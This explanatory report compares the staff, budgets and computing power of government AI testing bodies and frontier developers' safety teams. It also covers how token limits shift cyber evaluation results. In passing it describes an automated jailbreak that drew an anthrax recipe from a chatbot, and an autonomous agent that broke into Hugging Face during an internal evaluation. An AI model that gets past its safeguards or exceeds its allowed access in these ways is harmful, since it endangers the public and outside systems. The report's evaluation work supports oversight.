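# Government AI evaluators and frontier developers' safety teams: comparing their resources

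## What government evaluators and company safety teams each do

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up in November 2023, and Australia, Canada, France, Japan and others have followed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build these models test for many of the same dangers with their own staff. Governments want separate tests because a company has a commercial interest in the results of its own. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, in a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026.

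### Models and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and the company that trains it is a frontier developer. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within months, so the list keeps changing. Legal definitions need to be more stable, and they use different criteria. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 instead uses cyber skill. Federal agencies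 set a threshold with a classified benchmark, and a model above it counts as a "covered frontier model".

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including things its maker would rather it did not do. The British institute, for example, tests how far a model gets through a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Other evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026 through a partnership with the American testing centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

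A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get a model to give help that its protections should block. A New York Times reporter watched one in London. Four specialists asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe.

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the same model. If a model with its safeguards on declines to write an exploit, the tester can't tell whether it was unable to write one or only blocked. Developers therefore often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for capability tests, as the American centre, then called CAISI, explained in a May 2026 announcement. A safeguard test needs a model with the safeguards customers will get, or something close to them.

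Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its public release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement.

### From training to release

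GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a convenient example. The internal company steps described here are typical of frontier developers, not a record of what OpenAI did for this model.

Training begins with a long computation in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and the internal safety team can run quick automated evaluations on them to see whether a dangerous capability is emerging. In the next stage, post-training, the company teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Safety staff help decide what the model should refuse, and they prepare the examples and scoring used to train those refusals.

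When the model is nearly finished, staff run the full set of tests for dangerous abilities, and the results help the company decide how much protection the product needs. Other staff build that protection, which may include classifiers (smaller programs that screen prompts and answers), limits on who can use which functions, and systems that flag suspicious accounts. A red team tries to get past these safeguards as an attacker would.

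A government evaluator usually enters at about this stage, when the company has a nearly finished model and plans to release it. The British institute tested a pre-release version of Astra, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the OpenAI models in the tests lacked the barriers against cyberattack that the public versions have. OpenAI said it released Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help and requires a further security review for wider access. The institute's findings came out about two weeks after the release.

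The company decides whether to release a model, and it applies its own standard. Developers told a committee of British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. After release, company staff monitor use, act against abusers and fix weaknesses as they are found. Government evaluators may also test the model again at this stage, and the American centre's agreements provide for this.

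Because government evaluators enter late, no outside tester is present for much of a model's life. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast. A government test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent such an accident. The committee of MPs wants safeguards to apply while companies are still developing their systems.

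### Three government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not an independent regulator. Companies take part voluntarily. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model, and only legislation could change that. It also cannot block a release.

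Two events in September 2026 showed that developers can withhold models from UK AISI because submission is voluntary. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The MPs' committee has since called for a separate regulator with the power to delay or prohibit deployment, with UK AISI supplying technical evidence. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham still relied on voluntary cooperation, asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's expertise for independent evaluation (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for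 Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). It took its present name after a presidential order in September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

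According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's job is to be industry's main contact in the US government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to take part. The centre still had no permanent legal standing then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so an administration could reshape it without asking Congress.

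CAISSI also shares evaluation work with the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with NIST. The NSA decides which models the framework covers. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. The order also contains a clause against mandatory licensing or preclearance, quoted in Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), so neither CAISSI nor the NSA can use this framework to block a launch.

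The US government has other ways to stop a model. On 12 June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by switching both models off for every customer. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, writes that the trigger was a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, from a partner that CNN identified as Amazon. The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. CAISSI, the government's testing centre, belongs to the same department, but the power to impose the controls came from export law, not from CAISSI's own authority. Bills that would create a more direct power were still pending in late November. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland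 Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have drafted another that would let the government block unsafe models.

The EU AI Office is a different sort of body because it has statutory powers. The European Commission set it up in early 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, either directly or through outside experts. Developers are legally required to cooperate, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that refuse. The Act does not make developers obtain a licence before release, but the Commission can call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for not complying.

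### Different jobs

Government evaluators mostly find weaknesses rather than fix them. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told the New York Times that his group passes its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and then reports back. UK AISI can suggest fixes, and its staff research safeguards, but only the company can retrain the model, change the classifiers or postpone the launch.

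Comparisons of size depend on who is counted. A figure for a developer's "safety team" may include the people who run capability evaluations, the engineers who build safeguards, the staff who monitor customers, the researchers who study alignment (how to make a model behave as its makers intend), or all of them. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers several of these kinds of work. Signatories are to keep internal monitoring teams and check both capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Many people on a developer's safety team never run a test that a government would repeat. Many others who affect a model's safety, such as the engineers who train it, may not be counted.

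Government totals also cover several kinds of work. The AI Security Institute gives grants to outside researchers, advises ministers, and studies how AI systems influence people's views and how society might withstand misuse. CAISI helps industry write voluntary standards, assesses foreign rivals' models, and represents American interests abroad. The ratio of government to company totals therefore has no clear meaning. A fairer comparison would count the people on each side who can do a specific job, such as testing a new model's cyber ability, in the weeks before release.

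Even that count leaves out much of what makes a test good or bad. Four resources matter: staff and money, computing power, access to and familiarity with the model, and skill at elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability).

Staff and money limit how many risks an organization can evaluate at once. A cyber evaluation needs people who can break into networks, a biological one needs people who know laboratory work, and neither group can do the other's work. When several companies release models around the same time, a small team has to leave some models or risks untested.

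Computing power limits how long a model can work on a task and how many times it can try. A 32-step attack requires a lot of computation because the model reads and writes so much text. If the tester runs out of computing power at step 15, the score reflects that limit as much as the model's ability.

Access is which version of a model testers receive and for how long, and familiarity is what they know about it. Company staff may have worked with a model since its early checkpoints, while outside evaluators first get it near the end of development. Accounts differ on how much the outsiders learn about how it was made. UK AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. Both could be accurate if developers explain their safety work but not their training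 methods.

Testers can elicit behavior from a model through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In the anthrax test, plain requests failed but automated ones worked, so a tester who stopped after the first refusals would have reported that the safeguards worked. Capability evaluations can mislead in the same way, because a model that fails with clumsy tools may succeed with better ones. Success proves that the model can do the task, but failure may be due to either the model's limits or inadequate testing. Testers who are short of people, computation or time with the model will find it harder to tell which.

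## Counting staff, pay and budgets on both sides

UK AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI reportedly has 20 to 30 people. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees but does not appear to publish how many work on safety. These figures are not directly comparable, because UK AISI's excludes non-technical staff, CAISI's may include them, and Anthropic's covers the whole company.

### How to make a fair count

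A fair comparison counts only the staff who perform one function, such as cyber testing, excluding people like a company's alignment researchers or an institute's policy officials. Neither side seems to publish such detailed numbers, so anyone comparing them usually has to use a broader category and state what it includes.

Counting only technical staff removes some of the confusion. The AI Security Institute lists its technical staff separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams. A total for CAISSI would presumably include its Partnerships team, which manages agreements with companies and helps develop voluntary standards.

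The companies grow so fast that a company headcount from 2025 is a poor match for a government budget from 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Financial years also differ, with the British government's running from April to March and the US government's from October to September.

The easiest mistake is to compare a yearly budget with a multi-year one. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that UK AISI would get £240 million, which covers four years. Its yearly funding is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, but comparing the full four-year sum with CAISI's annual budget would put the ratio at 32.

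### UK AISI's budget and staff

In October 2025, UK AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published research budgets that give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The institute still quotes £66 million per financial year on its website, but its planned budget for 2026/27 is 9 percent lower, and inflation will reduce what the flat £60 million buys in later years. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations" and warned that it might move funds between years.

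On 23 October 2026, five days before the Budget, the government announced an "additional £120 million" for UK AISI, to pay for testing, research and work on technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period this sum covers, though the same list gives the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years". The trade association techUK also left out the period when it summarized the package after the Budget in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

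The yearly value of the new money therefore depends on when the government spends it. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, UK AISI gets an extra £40 million a year and its budget rises to £100 million. If some of the money arrives in 2026/27 and the government spreads it evenly over four years, the budget is £90 million a year. If the government spends it all in one year, the budget is £180 million that year and £60 million in the others. An even spread seems more likely because the institute has to employ people, but that is a guess, so £90 million to £100 million a year is an estimate.

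Other sums in the announcement are easy to confuse with UK AISI's funding. techUK totals the "AI security" part of the package at more than £415 million, but most of that goes to other work, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are not part of UK AISI's budget.

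The staff figure is firmer, but it is only a lower bound. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) wrote that UK AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Not all of these staff test models. The institute names seven research areas as examples, including cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and societal resilience. An even split of 100 people would put about 14 on each. The real split is surely uneven, but a team of that size would have to cover its subject for every developer whose models the institute tests, while a company's staff need only cover that company's models.

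Some of the budget also goes to outside researchers. UK AISI says it can mobilize more than £15 million in grants for them but does not say over how many years, so we cannot subtract a yearly amount. Spending it all in one year would use nearly a quarter of the 2025/26 budget.

### CAISSI, and why the press ratios differ

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. The loan covers two years, so Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding at about $15 million for the year. The extra $5 million is a substantial sum for testing, but a two-year loan is a weak basis for permanent posts. Members of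 Congress have proposed larger budgets.

Reporters disagree on how the two institutes' funding compares. Transformer wrote that UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding. A November Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISSI's funding at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both estimates are defensible, as converting the British figures to dollars shows. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound.

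| UK AISI's yearly budget | Ratio to CAISSI's $10m appropriation | Ratio to $15m with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| £66m ($89m), 2025/26 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| £60m ($81m), planned for 2026/27 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| £90m to £100m ($121m to $134m), if the new money is spread evenly | 12.1 to 13.4 | 8.1 to 8.9 |

Transformer's ratio fits the older British budget and the American total including the loan, while the Associated Press ratio fits the current British budget and the American appropriation alone. Neither includes the £120 million. If the British government spreads that money evenly and CAISSI's funding stays the same, the ratio will rise to between 8 and 13.

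These ratios compare only the two institutes, and the gap between their governments may be smaller. The NSA and other American agencies share the classified cyber work, and CAISI's $10 million does not include their spending on it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also has its own budget.

CAISSI's headcount is harder to establish than its funding. The centre has not confirmed the reported figure of 20 to 30 staff. NIST's web page *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, describes the teams as small but gives no number. Transformer's statement that UK AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff offers a rough check. If that compares CAISSI with UK AISI's 100 technical staff, CAISSI has at most 33 people, which is close to the reported range. If it uses UK AISI's total staff, CAISSI could be larger.

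NIST lists six CAISI teams, which cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. If CAISI has 20 to 30 staff, an even division would give each team three to five people. NIST says staff often work across teams, which helps, but a cyber team of that size would struggle to test models from two developers in the same fortnight.

### What Anthropic's filing allows

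Anthropic offers the best chance of a company figure because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October 2026 it published its registration statement, which American law requires before such a sale. Companies use these documents to tell investors about revenue, costs and risks, but they have less reason to break down their workforce by type of safety work. Press coverage of the filing has included no safety headcount or budget.

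Dividing Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 by its revenue per employee gives an estimate of roughly 5,300 employees. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206 percent on the year before, and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last 12 months. The growth rate implies revenue of about $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at nearly $4.6 billion, which leaves about $2.1 billion for the last quarter and brings the 12-month total to about $35 billion. If Anthropic used its average headcount over the year, the number at the end of September would be higher, since the company was growing.

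It is unknown how many of the 5,300 employees belong to an internal safety team. If the term covers every kind of safety work, a 2 percent share would be about 106 people, close to the size of UK AISI's technical staff. A 5 percent share would be 265 people, and a 10 percent share would be 530. The filing's reported figures don't support any one of these shares over the others.

Only some of Anthropic's safety staff would test capabilities before release, so UK AISI could have as many people testing dangerous capabilities as Anthropic, or more. Claims that companies outnumber government testers by ten or a hundred to one usually depend on defining safety staff very broadly or counting the whole company. UK AISI is probably outnumbered by all the frontier developers combined, but there is no public count to confirm it.

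Even less information is available for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests, usually describes the results but not how many people worked on them. Applying Anthropic's hypothetical shares to other companies would only add another guess.

The two sides differ much more clearly in money than in staff. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That is about $49 million a day, which exceeds UK AISI's planned 2026/27 budget in less than two days and equals CAISI's appropriation in about five hours. Most of this spending is unrelated to safety testing, since it also covers training models and serving customers. But one percent of it, $89.5 million, would match UK AISI's entire budget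 for 2025/26.

Safety research's share of that spending is as unclear as its share of the staff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, so it can give safety researchers more computing one month and less the next. Gan's economic model starts by assuming an allocation of 5 percent to safety research. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent about $450 million on it in six months, but the company has not disclosed the actual share.

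Public promises are not much better evidence of spending. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent systems. The pledge cannot be used as a current safety budget, because OpenAI has since added computing power and the pledge covered only one kind of safety research.

### Pay and recruitment

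Government evaluators compete with the companies for staff, and the companies can pay more. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector, but he gave no salary figures. There is no good like-for-like comparison of pay at UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the companies, so the size of the gap is unclear.

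The institutes' budgets set an upper limit on their average pay. If CAISSI has 25 people, its $10 million appropriation comes to $400,000 per person, which has to cover all its other spending as well as salaries. UK AISI's £60 million comes to £600,000 for each of its 100 technical staff, but it also pays for other employees and grants. Average pay must therefore be well below these amounts. Anthropic takes in $6.6 million in revenue per employee, so CAISSI's whole appropriation equals the revenue from about one and a half Anthropic employees. A company with that much revenue can outbid either institute for any individual it wants to hire.

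The EU has a similar difficulty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. The EU AI Office arguably needs technical experts more than UK AISI does, because it has to enforce a law. A company facing a fine will contest the Office's technical findings, and the Office will lose if its staff cannot defend them.

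Yet governments have hired some very senior people. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. CAISI has Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning models. Pay was evidently not decisive for them. Pay may matter more to mid-career engineers, who have less saved and do much of the work of running tests.

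Kratsios's answer is the "tour of duty", a limited period in government after which the person returns to industry or research. It suits specialists who would accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. It also brings in people who have recently worked with the newest models. But they then leave, often just when they have learned how the institute's tests work, and a team of four loses a quarter of its staff with each departure. Frequent movement between testers and companies can also create conflicts of interest.

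CAISSI faces obstacles to hiring besides a shortage of applicants. On 30 September 2026, all six of its teams were "not hiring at this time", and raising salaries would do little while there are no posts to fill. The centre employs only US citizens, which rules out many foreign researchers in American universities and companies, and it generally wants staff to work in its Washington or San Francisco office.

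### Departures and changes of leadership

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Trump administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. Arvind Raman, the acting director, also runs all of NIST.

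Other senior staff may no longer work full time for the centre either. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. If CAISI has 20 to 30 staff, that is 10 to 15 percent of them. The three might still direct its work from the White House, so the centre would not necessarily lose them. The Associated Press also mentions departures from the centre but doesn't say how many.

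The effect of this turnover on testing is hard to measure. Technical teams can keep working under an acting director, and two sources told Transformer that CAISI was continuing its tests and research. The turnover seems most likely to hurt recruitment. Burns's removal after four days gives researchers at frontier companies a reason to doubt that a government job would last, particularly if they work for a company the administration dislikes.

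UK AISI also has an interim director. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took the post in September 2025. An interim appointment that lasts more than a year isn't ideal, but the institute has had far less turnover than CAISI, which had three leaders in four months. It also has a planned budget up to 2030, which makes it easier to offer stable jobs.

### AI agents as safety staff

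Headcounts measure capacity less well than they did when people did nearly all the work. Companies now give much of it to AI agents, which are programs built on a model that can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A company employee with agents can do more than the same person without them, and a headcount doesn't show the difference. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's account of the prospectus. By Anthropic's count, its engineers' average daily output of code had reached 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. Volume of code is a crude measure, so this figure doesn't mean that each engineer does the work of 45 people.

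Anthropic also reported in September that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main research platform, doing research of all kinds. If 1 percent of them were doing safety work, that would be 300 agents, or three for every technical employee at UK AISI. Those 300 would add the equivalent of 30 people if each did a tenth of a specialist's work, or 150 if each did half. Both the share of agents doing safety work and the amount of work each does are assumptions, and they affect the estimate more than any uncertainty about how many people the company employs.

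Some evidence suggests that agents can do part of a safety team's job. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested Anthropic's automated alignment researchers on ten target failures in August 2026. Ten cases are too few to estimate how many human researchers such agents could replace. Routine parts of safety testing, such as writing test code, running it many times and sorting the results, are probably easier to hand over to agents than deciding which dangers to look for or whether a surprising result is real. People still have to check what the agents produce, so a company with 30,000 agents and few safety staff could run short of reviewers.

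Government evaluators can use agents too, and small teams may gain most from them. Gan, an academic economist working alone, used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft of the paper on safety computing. UK AISI can use released models in the same way. But a company's staff can use their newest model before outsiders have it, and can run it on the company's own computing. An institute has to pay for each hour of agent work out of its budget or accept credits from the companies it tests, as the AI Biosecurity Lab will. As agents do more of the work, the amount each side can do depends more on its funding.

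### The figures and how firm they are

In the table, "disclosed" means the organization or its parent body published the figure. Figures that the press took from a company filing also count as disclosed. "Reported" means the figure comes from press accounts, and "estimated" means it depends on the assumptions given.

| Measure | Figure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI technical staff | Over 100 | Disclosed | DSIT, July 2026 |
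| UK AISI budget, 2025/26 | £66m | Disclosed | DSIT, October 2025 |
| UK AISI planned budget, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Disclosed | DSIT, October 2025 |
| New money for UK AISI | £120m, period not stated | Disclosed | HM Treasury, October 2026 |
| UK AISI budget with the new money | £90m to £100m a year | Estimated | Even spread over three or four years to March 2030 |
| CAISSI staff | 20 to 30 | Reported | No confirmation on NIST's careers page |
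| CAISSI appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10m | Reported | FedScoop |
| CAISSI funding with the loan | About $15m a year for two years | Reported | Transformer |
| Anthropic employees, all functions | About 5,300 | Estimated | Revenue divided by revenue per employee |
| Anthropic safety staff, all kinds | About 106 to 530 | Estimated | Assumes 2 to 10 percent of employees; no disclosed figure found |
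| Anthropic computing and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | Disclosed | Company filing, via The Indian Express |
| Anthropic safety spending | No figure found | – | – |
| Safety staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No figure found | – | – |
| Agents running at once on Anthropic's main research platform | About 30,000, for all research | Disclosed | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Comparable pay at UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the companies | No figure found | – | – |

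## The computing power a test needs and who pays for it

A government evaluator with enough staff still needs computing power, and the amount it has can change the result of a test. Training a model, running it during a test and doing safety research on its weights require different machines and different kinds of permission from the developer, so an institute with plenty of computing power for one may be unable to do another.

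### Training, testing and research on weights

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training takes by far the most computing power, but evaluators test models that companies have already trained, so the companies pay for it.

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, but only a computer that holds the weights can do it. The developer of a closed model normally keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents. Testers send text over the internet, the developer's machines generate the response, and the developer charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. An institute testing a closed model therefore needs money or credit with the developer more than it needs a supercomputer.

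Some safety researchers need a model's weights because they retrain the model or examine its internal calculations. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that leaving dangerous data out of a model's training is an effective safeguard, but that further training may undo it. An outsider can't check whether further training undoes the safeguard in a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights or does the extra training itself.

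The largest resource the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists is priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. That sum covers national programmes with many users and is not part of the institute's budget. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists 5,444 H100 chips for one of the machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol. If every chip ran all year, that would be about 48 million chip-hours. Researchers in fields such as fusion and medicine can apply for 50,000 to 1.4 million of those hours per project under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, so a single large project could take about 3 percent of the year's total. UK AISI does not appear to publish its own share.

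However much computing time UK AISI gets, it can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra itself, because Anthropic and OpenAI hold the weights. It can run open-weight models, which are not far behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safety findings from open-weight models may also apply to closed ones, but confirming that requires testing the closed models on their developers' machines.

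### How scores rise with the token limit

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Evaluators usually cap it to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference to hacking tests, because a model that hadn't succeeded early tended to lose track of its work or fail to recover from a mistake.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, showed that this had changed. UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far above the usual limits. Models can't hold that much text at once, so a tool condensed the earlier part of the record during each attempt.

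The newer models benefited from token limits 10 to 50 times the usual ones, while the older models gained less. Models solved about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but the increase costs ten times as much.

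AISI published the success rates at each token limit as curves, not figures. Its post describes a model going from 5 percent success at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million, but this is an illustration, not a result. AISI also warns that the samples were too small to give precise success rates.

In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work beyond hacking. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts it was told whether its answers were right and could try again, and in the other five it could try again without this feedback. The table gives the average gain from raising the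 token limit above the top of the range that published evaluations normally use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (top of range) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
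| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains have margins of error almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The software gains look much smaller than the rise of about 25 percent reported in AISI's post on the same two benchmarks, because the post's starting point is 1 million tokens and the paper's is the top of the usual range. The models had already made most of that 25 percent gain by then.

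McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two UK AISI cyber tests. On the first, a set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. No model completed the second, the 32-step attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 50 million tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level hacking tasks. With up to 100 million, it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, although a newer version that McFadyen and colleagues analysed levelled off before reaching that limit.

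Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, where it can't, all six models stopped improving within the usual limit. Neither study tested questions about making a biological weapon, but these may be more like HealthBench, since a model can't run the laboratory experiment to see whether its advice works. If so, an institute with little money should save high token limits for cyber tests.

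How the tester divides the tokens also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The short attempts raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67 to 70 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. For long technical tasks, then, many short attempts are a poor substitute for a few long ones.

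### The effect on the measured trend

UK AISI tracks models' progress in hacking with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A low token limit shortens the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens, so the longest fail first. As a rough guide, AISI says an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work.

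Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made progress look faster. With the lower limit, UK AISI had estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with the higher limit. For example, a doubling time of four months with the lower limit would shorten to two and a half months with the higher one.

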